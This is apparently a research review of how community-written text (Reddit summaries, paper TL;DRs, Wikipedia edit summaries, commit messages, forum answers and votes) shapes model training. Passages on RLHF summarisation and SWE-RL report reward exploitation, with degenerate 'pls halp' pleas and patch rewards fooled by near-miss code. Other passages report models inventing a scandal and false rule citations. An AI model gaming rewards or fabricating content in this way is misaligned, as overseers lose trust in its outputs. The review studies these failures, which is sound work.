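Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers that a good summary "tries to accomplish the same purpose" as the original post. Purpose was fourth in a list of six criteria, after essence, clarity and accuracy, and criteria nearer the top generally got more weight. The last criterion was whether the summary matched the post's style. Separate instructions for rating coverage used asking for advice as an example of a purpose that a summary should match. So when a post asks for advice, a request for advice in its summary is part of the task the researchers intended, not carry-over.

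For news articles, the researchers told labellers to give less weight to matching the article's intent, so they had evidently thought about which authors' purposes to keep. But a preference model trained on Reddit comparisons could still learn that summaries should include a request for advice, even when the author hadn't made one.

The researchers tested this on r/tifu, where people tell stories and don't usually want advice, by adding "What should I do?" to the end of authors' TL;DRs. The preference model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original higher 74.5% of the time. The model with 1.3 billion did so only 34.3% of the time, so it usually favored the version with the pointless question. At least in the smaller model's scoring, a habit from one group of authors clearly carried over to another.

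A preference for length might explain some of this, because the extra question makes the summary longer. It doesn't explain why the two models differed, because their bias towards length was about the same. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the smaller model preferred the improved version 64% of the time and the larger one 66%, compared with 76% for human judges. Both models received the name of the forum as part of the input, and the larger one may have been better at using it to work out whether the author wanted advice. Andreas's account of language models would suggest this, but one test with two models is weak evidence for it.

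Reinforcement learning can turn such a preference into an obvious habit. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the preference model's score when the summariser moved away from the imitation model it started as:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{im}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the summariser gives to summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi_{\text{im}}$ is the imitation model's probability, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the penalty and trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter preference model. The summaries became long and ungrammatical, and labellers disliked them even though the preference model scored them highly. All eight published examples end with a plea, seven of them with some version of "pls halp", but only four of the authors' own TL;DRs for those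 posts contain a question.

The pleading grew as the summariser moved away from the imitation model, so the preference model must have been rewarding it. If the pleading had come only from imitating Reddit users, it should have faded. The source could still be partly the Reddit authors, because the preference model began as an imitation model before it learned from the labellers.

With the normal penalty, the summaries were much more sensible, though they could still misstate a request. A 28-year-old asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics, and mentioned in passing that he lived in San Jose. In the summary OpenAI published, he asks whether it is too late for him "given I live in San Jose CA".

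### Authors and reviewers of scientific papers

Reddit has only one TL;DR for each post, so it can't show what a different writer would have chosen to say. Scientific papers make this comparison possible. *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents SciTLDR, a dataset of 5,411 one-line summaries of 3,229 computer-science papers. Authors wrote some of these summaries when submitting to OpenReview, a site that conferences use for peer review, so the readers would include the reviewers who helped decide whether to accept the paper.

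The other summaries come from the reviews. Reviewers often begin by describing the paper, and the researchers hired computer-science students to condense the first 128 words of a review into 15 to 25 words. The students kept the reviewer's wording where they could and left out criticism and excess detail, so these summaries are partly found text and partly text written on request.

Two computer scientists recorded what kinds of information appeared in both summaries of 76 papers.

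| Information in the summary | Authors | From reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Area or topic | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Type of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Details of the work | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Problem or motivation | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Results | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Authors called their work valuable in 18 summaries, while 6 summaries from reviews included such a claim. Authors also mentioned results more often, and summaries from reviews gave more space to how the work was done. With 76 papers, only the difference in claims of value is too large to easily attribute to chance.

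One paper proposes a way to set the starting values of a very wide neural network. In the author's summary, the researchers "demonstrate its competitive performance". The summary from a review mentions "experimental results on small datasets". Both describe the same experiments and could be accurate, but they would give a reader different impressions of how well the method works.

The instructions to the students may have widened the gap. Reviewers usually give their verdict after describing the paper, so the first 128 words would often contain no praise, and the students may also have cut some of it as excess detail. The gap is consistent with authors promoting their work, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the reviewers' purposes from that of the students' instructions. The two kinds of summary also share little wording. On average, only 15% of the distinct words in a pair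 appeared in both.

All the summaries that Cachola and colleagues used for training came from authors. The two model outputs that they print for the neural-network paper use the first person ("We propose", "We study"), as if one of the researchers had written them, and one calls the approach "principled". Training on authors' summaries could explain this, but so could copying from the papers, which are also written in the first person. The researchers' measure of informativeness counts the kinds of information in a summary, so it doesn't measure whether the models' summaries praised papers as often as the authors' did.

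To check accuracy, the researchers asked 29 authors to rate summaries of their own papers, 64 in all. Both models' summaries averaged 2.5 out of 3. An author is well placed to spot a factual error, but has less reason to object to a summary that makes the work sound important. The test scores relied less on authors' views, because each model received credit for its best match with any available summary of the paper, whether from the author or a review.

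Other researchers have since looked for summaries by people with no stake in a paper's acceptance. *Not too long do read* (2025) describes CiteSum, a dataset that uses the sentences in which later papers cite earlier ones. Those writers have purposes too. They mention a paper to explain their own work, and may describe only the part they improved on.

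## Edit summaries and commit messages

Wikipedia editors and programmers also describe their own work, but their readers can see the work itself. Someone who changes a Wikipedia article can add an edit summary, a short comment shown beside a link to the change in the article's history. Programmers attach a commit message to each change they save in a project's history. Readers of either note can open a diff, a comparison of the old and new versions, so the author doesn't need to repeat what it shows. The author may want to get the change accepted by reviewers, make it easier to find later, or simply log it.

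One Wikipedia editor added the year of a speech by Fidel Castro and summarised the edit as "in 1982". Another wrote "added artist". Both notes are adequate for someone looking at the diff, but they are weaker examples for a model that should describe edits fully. Developers have also used such notes as instructions for making the edit, and nobody could follow "added artist" without knowing which artist to add.

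### An audit of 100 edit summaries

In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) set out to build a model that suggests edit summaries, because 46% of edits to English Wikipedia in August 2023 had none. To see whether the existing summaries were good enough to learn from, two of the researchers each judged the same 100 summaries from that month, 25 from each of four groups of editors. They left out edits by bots and edits involved in undoing other people's changes.

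In the table, the lower figure in each range is the share of summaries for which both coders said yes, and the higher figure is the share for which at least one did.

| Editors | Says what changed | Says why | Vague or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 76–88% | 20–44% | 40–64% |
| Fewer than 10 edits | 76–84% | 36–48% | 24–52% |
| 10 to 1,000 edits | 76–88% | 28–52% | 16–36% |
| More than 1,000 edits | 72–84% | 20–40% | 12–32% |
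| All | 75–86% | 26–46% | 23–46% |

Overall, the researchers estimated that about 80% of edit summaries described what changed, 30% to 40% explained why, and 35% were vague or misleading. Most of the vague or misleading summaries were probably not attempts to deceive, because the coders included summaries such as "updated", which doesn't specify what the editor updated, and summaries that mention only part of an edit.

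The coders agreed about what changed for 89% of the summaries, about why for 80%, and about vagueness for 77%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.65, 0.57 and 0.50 respectively. So whether a summary misleads is partly a matter of opinion.

Experienced editors wrote fewer vague and misleading summaries, but they gave reasons no more often than anyone else. Each group had only 25 summaries, so one summary changes a figure by 4 percentage points, and only the gap in vagueness between anonymous and experienced editors is large enough to take seriously. Because the groups were the same size, the overall figures also represent Wikipedia as a whole poorly, since a small number of people make a large proportion of its edits.

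### Reasons that the diff doesn't contain

The coders also judged what a language model could work out from the diff alone. They thought it could describe the change in 96% to 99% of cases, but explain the reason for it in only 8% to 28%. They agreed less about the reasons, with a kappa of 0.32. An editor's reason often lies outside the text, for example in a new source or a news event. If someone changes the year a footballer joined a club, the diff looks the same whether the old year was a typing error or the transfer fell through.

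Editors gave reasons for their edits more often than the coders thought a model could infer those reasons. A model that learns to give reasons as often as editors do must therefore guess some of them, much as the models trained on BBC introductions had to guess the year of an election. Its best guess is the reason editors usually give for that kind of edit.

Šakota and colleagues print what looks like such a guess. An editor had deleted the word "However" and complained in the summary that it made no sense there. A model trained only on human summaries called the word "deprecated, ambiguous" and cited MOS:RELTIME, a section of Wikipedia's style manual on expressions that go out of date, such as "recently". That section has nothing to do with "however". Citing a rule helps an editor whose change might be challenged, and the model copied this practice without having a rule that applied. This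 is a clear example of carry-over, but it is only one, and the researchers did not count how often this model invented reasons.

### Training on human, synthetic and mixed summaries

Before training, the researchers removed many of the human summaries. They dropped edits that others had reverted, since many of these are vandalism. They also dropped the reverts, because people who undo an edit tend to give reasons that a model couldn't find in the diff. They excluded editors with fewer than 30 edits and kept at most three edits with the same summary.

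For the synthetic data, they had GPT-3.5 write summaries for 100,000 edits that had none. They gave it five examples in the prompt and asked only for what had changed. They then trained five copies of a small model, with about 220 million parameters, on 100,000 examples each. The five training sets were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% synthetic.

The researchers first scored the models on how close in meaning their summaries were to the editors' own. The models trained on 75% and 100% synthetic data did significantly better than the one trained only on human summaries, even though human summaries were the standard. The researchers think the synthetic summaries are easier to learn from because they express the main information in a simpler and more regular form.

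Three master's students then compared four summaries of each of 99 edits and picked the best and the worst. GPT-4 did best overall and the model trained only on human summaries did worst. The model trained only on synthetic summaries roughly matched the editors' summaries, ranking above them on 22 edits, below them on 24, and tying on the rest.

The human-trained model also wrote worse summaries than the people it imitated, so the vagueness of their summaries can't be the whole explanation. One editor corrected a link from the 7th to the 5th edition of an awards ceremony and explained the mistake, but the model's summary of that edit was just "5th". An editor who writes so little still knows what the edit was for, whereas a small model can learn to write briefly without learning to pick the detail that matters.

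The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editors' purposes. The synthetic summaries came from one writer with one set of instructions, and they described different edits. The students' guidelines also called for complete coverage and discouraged uncommon abbreviations, which suits the intended task better than it suits editors writing for one another.

Editors were still better at giving reasons. The researchers examined 150 summaries in detail. Among those the students had picked as best, 70% of the editors' summaries gave a correct reason, compared with 45% of the synthetic-trained model's and 36% of GPT-4's. These groups are small, but the difference makes sense because the editors knew why they had made the change.

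### Edit summaries as instructions

In *Text Editing by Command*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2020) reversed the task by treating the editor's comment as a command. They collected nearly 12 million Wikipedia edits that each changed a single sentence, and trained a model to write the new sentence from the old one, the text around it, the comment and some text from a web search.

Half of the comments were no more than three words long. The researchers measured how well the inserted words matched the comment in meaning, giving more weight to rare words. The average was 0.27, where 1 would mean complete coverage, compared with 0.51 for the search results. In one case the comment was only "Reword", but the edit added that TikTok's mode for children blocks user profiles, direct messages and comments on other people's videos.

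The comments still helped the model, which reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 30% of cases. This fell to 20% without the comments and 18% without the search results. The search results probably helped more than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers had included keywords from the finished sentence in their searches. Crowdworkers judging which version better carried out the command preferred the editor's 41% of the time and the model's 27%, and had no preference in the rest. The researchers suspect the judges found many of the commands hard to interpret.

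Chen, Li and Wan (2023), in *WikiIns*, checked how many comments contain enough information to serve as instructions. Annotators judged for about 20,000 edits whether someone could reproduce the new sentence from the old one and the comment. They kept 6,060 edits and rewrote the comments for 1,584 of those, so fewer than a quarter of the comments were usable as originally written.

The researchers then trained T5 on 4,060 edits at a time and tested it on 1,000 others that had passed the same check.

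| Training examples | New sentences reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Checked edits without comments | 9.2% |
| Random edits with editors' comments | 17.4% |
| Checked edits with editors' comments | 27.4% |
| Checked edits, some comments rewritten | 30.8% |

Choosing better examples raised the score by 10 percentage points, and rewriting comments added 3.4. Some of the first gain may come from a closer match between the training and test edits, because checking also changed the kinds of edit in the dataset. An automatic classifier labeled 87% of the checked edits as grammar, phrasing or formatting changes, compared with 57% in the earlier dataset. This difference is consistent with editors writing comments for people who can see the diff, because an editor who adds a fact rarely repeats all of it in the comment, whereas "Fix spelling" is a complete instruction.

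### Plans written after the edit

In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a writing assistant on about five million Wikipedia edits. Each editor's comment served as both a plan for the edit and an explanation of it. They dropped edits that other editors had reverted, treating a revert as a sign of low quality, but still found many comments too noisy to make good plans.

They therefore trained another copy of the model to describe edits, and used it to write several possible plans, $e_1, \dots, e_k$, for each one. They kept the plan that made the real edit most probable:

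$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e_j} P(x_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{old}}, D, e_j)$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are the text before and after the edit, and $D$ is a set of background documents. Editors have no reason to write comments that score well on this measure. The researchers also made 80% of the new plans start with a verb, because they expected users to write commands. Training on these plans raised the average score on six editing tests from 42.0 to 43.6 out of 100. The score compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human edit.

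Editors usually describe an edit they have already decided on or made, so whatever they say they are adding exists, at least in their own view. But a user who writes a comment as a plan for the model can ask for something that doesn't exist. When the researchers had the model write an encyclopedia entry about itself, they gave it the plan "Add info on the scandal", although none of its background documents mentioned one. The model invented a scandal about internet censorship. Its training on editors' comments would have included few cases where the right response was to add nothing.

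Schick and colleagues consider accepting false premises a general problem with pretrained language models, so the comments may not be the cause. At the next step, they let the model write its own plan. It wrote "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the text about the scandal, which it would also have learned to do from Wikipedia's edit history.

### Four terabytes of commits

Commit messages look more promising as instructions because many programmers write them in the imperative, as in "Add a test for empty input". In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 57.7 million GitHub commits, almost 4 terabytes of data, in a dataset called CommitPack. They cut it to 702,062 commits, or about 2 gigabytes, for training a model to follow instructions. BigCode, the research collaboration behind the project, says in its *Dataset Card for CommitPackFT* that the remaining messages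 "resemble natural language instructions".

The researchers kept a message only if it started with a capital letter and a verb from a long list, such as "add", "fix" or "remove", and contained more than four words. They removed messages that referred to a numbered problem report, contained "work in progress", "I'm" or "signed-off-by", or thanked someone. An earlier round of filtering had removed "update", "can't you see i'm updating the time?" and "no message".

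These rules show roughly what else commit messages are for. "Signed-off-by" records who vouches for a change, and "work in progress" warns people not to rely on it yet. Some messages include "[skip ci]", a command that stops the project's automatic tests from running. The researchers deleted that tag and kept the rest of the message. They also had a rule against "put the thingie in the thingie", which its author can't have meant to be informative.

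The cut from 57.7 million commits to 702,062 overstates how many messages were unsuitable, because other rules limited the length of the code. The average length of a file before its commit fell from 3,270 words to 59, so these rules must have removed many clear messages along with the long files. The paper doesn't report how many commits each rule removed.

The rules also test a message's form more than its completeness. BigCode gives the example "Change to sin() function with noise", from a short program that plots data. The programmer did replace random numbers with a noisy sine curve, but also raised the number of points from 20 to 30 and changed the range of the horizontal axis. The message mentions neither change. A model trained on this pair has to predict both, and learns that following an instruction can involve changes that nobody asked for. The researchers also used only the first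 line of each message, leaving out the longer text where programmers often give their reasons.

Even so, training on the filtered commits made a model better at fixing bugs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder, an open model for writing code, on 5,000 of them along with a collection of chat conversations. Its success rate at fixing bugs in short Python functions rose from 8.7% to 30.4%. Training on the conversations without the commits helped significantly less. About a fifth of the filtered commits were bug fixes, and a programmer who fixes a bug wants much the same change as a user who asks for a fix.

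StarCoder had already seen parts of the larger collection during pretraining. When the researchers formatted the bugs as commits, the original model often did better than the version trained on instructions. The strict filtering may therefore have helped less with teaching the model to edit code than with getting it to respond to ordinary requests.

### Merged changes as targets

In more recent work, the code change itself is often the target, as in the pull requests that Singhal and colleagues used for NVIDIA's models. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used reinforcement learning for this purpose. They gathered pull requests that maintainers had merged, meaning accepted into the project, and selected some that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and wrote a patch, a set of changes to the code. The reward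 was

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 2M/T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches of text that match the developer's patch, and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two patches. Identical patches score 1.

Early in the project, the researchers showed the model only the files the developer had changed, and it learned to edit every file it was given. No developer had been trying to do that, so the habit came from how the researchers had assembled the examples. They corrected it by adding related files the developer had not changed.

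The finished model, based on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That was the best reported result in early 2025 for a model with under 100 billion parameters, though the model wrote 500 patches for each problem and used tests to choose among them. With one attempt and the right files supplied, it solved 34.8%. A version trained by imitation, on synthetic examples built from the same pull requests along with other data, solved 29.6%. The benchmark runs tests to check whether a patch works, so rewarding similarity to developers' patches helped the model write working code.

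Maintainers reviewing a pull request consider whether the code works, whether they can read it and maintain it for years, and whether it fits the rest of the project. The reward reflects these concerns only where they affected the wording of the merged patch. The text shows the project's naming habits and the size of the change, so the model has a reason to follow those habits and keep a small fix small.

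It is harder to tell from a patch's wording whether the code works. Suppose the merged patch is 200 characters long and depends on the symbol "<=". A model that writes "<" instead and copies everything else scores 0.997 for similarity, although the bug may remain. A correct patch of the same length that shares only half its characters with the developer's scores 0.5. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equally good solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one and became worse at fixing bugs.

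The reward also gives credit for anything that maintainers merely tolerated, such as an awkward variable name or unrelated tidying in the same pull request. It contains no information about what maintainers reject, because the researchers used only merged changes. They also collected reviewers' comments but did not use them in the prompt or the reward. In future work they planned to let the model run the code, which would let them reward a working fix however the model wrote it. Readability and ease of maintenance would still need another measure.

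## Forum answers as examples to imitate

Unlike maintainers who accept a patch, people who answer questions on Stack Exchange or Reddit usually don't have to live with the results, and they may never find out whether their advice worked. Most of them probably want to help the person who asked, but they may also want to build a reputation, correct someone else's answer, amuse other readers, or talk about their own experience.

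On Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, users gain 10 reputation points for each upvote on an answer, and points bring privileges such as editing other people's posts. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) describes a survey of 70 users, half of whom said they aimed to raise their reputation. About a quarter wanted badges, which the site awards for particular kinds of activity. The researchers recruited respondents through an advertisement on the site and paid them $10 each, so the respondents may not be typical users.

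Answering often is a good way to earn points. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) found 109 people who had posted much the same security code in reply to more than one question. In 46 of the 103 pairs of copies the researchers examined, the code didn't directly answer the questions.

### Remarks to the rest of the thread

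Explain Like I'm Five is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a dataset of 272,000 questions, each with its highest-scoring answer as the reference. The answers average 130 words. OpenAI later took questions from the dataset and paid trained writers to answer them for WebGPT, a model that searches the web. The writers looked for sources first and drew heavily on what they found.

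*How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022) compared 411 answers by Reddit users with 98 by OpenAI's writers. Linguistics students labelled the role of each sentence in the answers.

| Role of the sentence | Reddit users | Commissioned writers |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | 28% | 35% |
| Further explanation | 30% | 28% |
| Background or related facts | 18% | 26% |
| Example | 13% | 8% |
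| Outline of what follows | 1% | 3% |
| Other | 10% | 0% |

The "other" sentences are mostly about the author or the forum. One author credits "the person who installed my heat pump", another sends the asker to a different forum for the explanation, and a third complains about upvoted misinformation. Some of these remarks help readers decide how far to trust an answer, but a model that copies them refers to experiences it hasn't had or a thread it can't see.

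Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, trained a model on ELI5 and printed its answer to the question of why most boats are white. After listing reasons, the model added "Edit: I forgot to mention that the other answers" about visibility were also true. It hadn't edited anything, and there were no other answers. The remark is a clear case of carry-over from Reddit, where it would make sense because people can read the existing replies before adding their own.

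It may not be a common one. Xu and colleagues also labelled 115 answers from this system and found fewer "other" sentences than in the human answers, though the comparison is rough because the students agreed less often about the model's sentences. A more basic problem was that 78 of the 193 model answers the researchers first checked (40%) were judged not to form a valid pair with the question, usually because they didn't address it. The rate for Reddit users was 19%.

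### What LIMA discarded

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a small number of good examples could turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers used 1,000 examples, of which 750 came from community sites: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

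"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" treats answers on Stack Exchange and wikiHow as close enough to those of a helpful assistant to collect automatically. It describes Reddit as better at entertaining people than helping them, since a sarcastic comment often gets more votes than a serious one. The researchers therefore picked stories from Reddit by hand, and used questions from the general forum r/AskReddit, without the answers, only to test the model.

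For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to a question if it had a score of at least 10, then applied further rules, which they present as a way to match the style of an assistant. The rules also list things that answerers do for reasons of their own. The right-hand column gives possible reasons.

| Rule | What the answerer may have been doing |
|---|---|
| Discard answers under 1,200 characters | Getting the asker moving again with a quick fix |
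| Discard answers over 4,096 characters | Writing a reference article for later visitors |
| Discard answers that use "I" or "my" | Telling a story, or vouching for a method |
| Discard answers that mention other answers or the site | Correcting or adding to a rival's reply |
| Delete links and images | Sending the reader elsewhere for the explanation |

The rules can only detect wording. "I would check the cable first" is good advice, but it fails the first-person rule. An answer written purely to contradict a rival passes if it doesn't mention the rival. Deleting a link doesn't supply the explanation that the author left out.

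To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of their responses from 1 to 6, and the copy trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. This is a sizeable gain from data selection alone, but the experiment can't show which rule produced it, because the filtered answers had higher scores from voters, fewer personal remarks and a minimum length. A model trained on longer answers would probably write longer ones, and GPT-3.5 may have graded those higher for their length.

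The researchers increased the number of filtered examples from the same source up to 16-fold, and the grades stayed level. One would expect this if the remaining faults were habits the answerers shared, although the model may simply have learned all it could from examples of this kind.

As the 65-billion-parameter LIMA model trained, it became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, while the quality of its own responses rose. So a model can get better at answering while matching forum answers less closely, as measured by the loss. Part of the explanation may be technical, since a model that trains repeatedly on 1,000 examples becomes too sure of its choices, and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes even if most of the choices are good.

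The rule excluding first-person answers applied only to Stack Exchange. When someone asked LIMA how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model began its advice by claiming to have used Benadryl on dogs before. It could have learned to talk this way from the Reddit stories, the researchers' own answers, or the far larger amount of forum text in its pretraining data.

### Long answers and unused evidence

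Fan and colleagues collected web pages for each ELI5 question so that a model could base its answer on evidence. Later researchers added Wikipedia passages for the same purpose. The Reddit users had written their answers without this material, mostly from what they already knew.

Krishna and colleagues built a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and writes an answer from them. In April 2021 it had the best published results on ELI5. They then had the system answer the questions again using random passages instead of the retrieved ones. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely a text matches the Reddit answers.

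| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Model's answer, with retrieved passages | 24.4 |
| Model's answer, with random passages | 24.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Human answer to a random question | 16.2 |

Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones made almost no difference. People who compared the two versions preferred the answer based on retrieved passages 40% of the time and the one based on random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. With a different sampling setting, they slightly preferred the answers based on random passages.

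The researchers suspect that the training answers taught the model to ignore the passages it was given. The Reddit answers aren't examples of using sources, because they were written before anyone attached passages to them. They share little wording with those passages, so the passages do little to help a model predict them. The researchers also suggest that the model could often rely on answers it had already learned, since at least 81% of the test questions they sampled also appeared in the training data in different words.

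Longer answers also tend to score higher. When Krishna and colleagues cut their model's answers short, its ROUGE-L score fell. Its full answers averaged 187 words, while example answers from an earlier ELI5 model averaged 59. A long forum-style answer has more chances to match the reference, even if it is partly off topic. But readers preferred the longest human answer 68% of the time and the model's answer 14% of the time, although the human answers scored lower.

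### Code that makes the error go away

A program that connects securely to a server checks the server's certificate to make sure that the server is genuine, and reports an error if the check fails. A popular solution on Stack Overflow is code that accepts every certificate, which removes both the error and the protection.

Fischer and colleagues audited 1,429 answers that contained Java security code. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about secure connections, accepted or not, 70% were insecure. The researchers only searched for code that appeared in more than one place, so these rates describe repeated code and may not hold for the whole site.

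The researchers found no sign that anyone who posted insecure answers had meant to mislead. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers had 32 members, 13 of them accepted. One warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six had comments that discussed the danger. The other 25 had no warning. Such an answer may be all someone needs to get past an error while testing an app on their own computer, but a model trained on it learns the fix without learning when it is safe.

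Some answers were reasonable when people wrote them, before researchers broke the methods the answers recommend. But in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were already obsolete when posted. Users had updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers.

Audits of a changing site can also go out of date. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six security studies on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The two that held up were about the misuse of cryptography in Java, which is close to the subject of Fischer and colleagues' audit.

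### Following one snippet into chatbots

In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues traced a flaw through the sources programmers learn from. A short program for serving files over the web, posted on a code-sharing site in 2010, lets visitors read files outside the public folder. Someone pointed this out in 2012, but others tested the program with browsers and other common tools and declared it safe. Those tools tidy up a web address before sending it, which hides the flaw, but an attacker can avoid them. The code later spread to Mozilla's documentation, Stack Overflow and several programming courses. The researchers found 1,756 public GitHub projects in which they could exploit the flaw.

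They then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a simple file server.

| Request | Programs with the flaw, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 |
| Now make it secure (same conversation) | 42 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 |

Asking for security from the start helped less than asking for it afterwards. The chatbots included GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

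The study can't establish that the chatbots learned the flaw from forums. The researchers don't know whether the GitHub projects or the teaching material had more influence. A model might also make the same mistake without seeing this code, since the flawed version is the obvious way to write the program. To find out, researchers would have to remove the snippet from the training data and retrain the model.

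Few researchers have run experiments of that kind. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on code models and their training data. Ten linked vulnerable training code to vulnerable output, and 14 linked incorrect or outdated code to incorrect output. Most developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to trace a fault to its source. Where researchers did change the data, the effects varied. Removing code with syntax errors only reduced invalid output from 7.13% to 6.68%. In another study, a carefully checked set of security fixes worked better than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. These experiments mainly concern code in general, so they support the mechanism more than they support any claim about forums.

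### Forum answers in recent training data

Developers still train on question-and-answer sites, usually as a small part of a mixture. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Stack Exchange supplies 0.56 billion of the 150 billion tokens in a late training stage, or 0.4%. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses 10,444 questions from ELI5 for reinforcement learning.

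*UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data is only 2.5% instruction data, made up of Stack Exchange and FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. Its developers credit this small share with teaching the model to follow instructions to some extent before any further training. They didn't test the two sources separately, so the forum answers may account for only part of the effect.

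### What a real question brings out

People who ask for help often misunderstand their own problem, and a good answer tells them so. Xu and colleagues found that about 10% of the Reddit answers rejected an assumption in the question, while none of the 100 commissioned answers did. If the true rates were equal, such a gap would almost never occur by chance, though OpenAI may have chosen questions with fewer false premises. Correcting false assumptions is valuable in an assistant. A writing model trained on Wikipedia edits, by contrast, invented a scandal when its instructions implied there was one.

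Xu and colleagues counted these corrections as invalid pairs because they wanted to study answers that accept the question's premise. A developer who used the same test to clean a training set would remove the corrections.

Only 1% of the commissioned writers' answers failed to address the question properly, compared with 10% of the Reddit answers. That fits with the writers being paid to finish a task. Fan and colleagues rated Reddit higher, judging that 94.5% of 500 answers fully addressed the question, but they checked different answers and used a different standard.

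Forum users often correct an answer in their replies to it. In one Stack Overflow thread, the accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, a weak method of encryption. Several people pointed out the weakness in comments, and in 2013 someone posted a secure alternative. A dataset that keeps only the accepted answer would include the mistake without the correction. *SOSecure* (2025) retrieves such discussions to help make model-written code safer.

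Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, and the share of excellent responses in conversation rose from 45% to 76%. They adapted 20 of the conversations from Stack Exchange comment threads, which they edited to sound like an assistant, and wrote the other ten themselves. The gain may therefore come from training on any conversation at all, rather than from the forum threads in particular.

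Human judges also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that started from the same pretrained model and learned from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. This suggests that a small set of well-chosen human answers can be more useful than a much larger set of synthetic ones, but the researchers wrote 200 of LIMA's examples themselves. A fairer test of forum answers would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with Reddit users' answers and the other with commissioned ones. OpenAI's writers answered questions from ELI5, so some questions already have both kinds of answer.

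## Votes as a measure of quality

Readers of a forum thread also produce training data when they vote. On Reddit, someone who had made a cheesecake with half the sugar asked why recipes call for so much. One reply explained that sugar balances the cream cheese, butter and eggs, and it got 101 votes. Another, from someone who said they always halve the sugar too, got 15. A developer can use these scores to train a preference model to rate the explanation above the personal habit, in which case the found target is the readers' choice between the replies rather than the text of either one.

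*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) takes this thread from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments and their scores. Each voter clicked an arrow beside a single comment, for whatever reason they had. Nobody had asked the voters which reply was better, and many readers probably didn't vote.

### How votes become training pairs

A Reddit comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, according to Hugging Face. Developers turn scores into training data by taking two replies to the same post and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Wang and colleagues, who built the preference model WorldPM, did this with answers from Stack Exchange and counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. They had to leave out much of the site because most questions have only one answer and many answers have no upvotes. The model then learns from the pairs with the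 same loss it would use for hired raters' comparisons.

A plain pair records which reply won but not by how much. In the cheesecake thread, two more replies got 14 and 9 votes, and most methods would treat 15 votes against 14 as the same evidence as 101 against 9. Cho and colleagues instead estimate the chance $p$ that people prefer one reply to another from the two vote counts, $v_1$ and $v_2$. In its simplest version, the estimate is

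$$p = \frac{v_1 + 1}{v_1 + v_2 + 2}$$

This gives 91% for 101 votes against 9, and 52% for 15 against 14. They train the writing model towards these percentages, whereas ordinary preference training would push it towards certainty.

The formula treats each vote as if a reader had compared both replies and picked one. Reddit users vote on each comment separately, so they can upvote both, and they may never scroll down to the one with fewer votes. The formula also assumes that people vote independently of one another.

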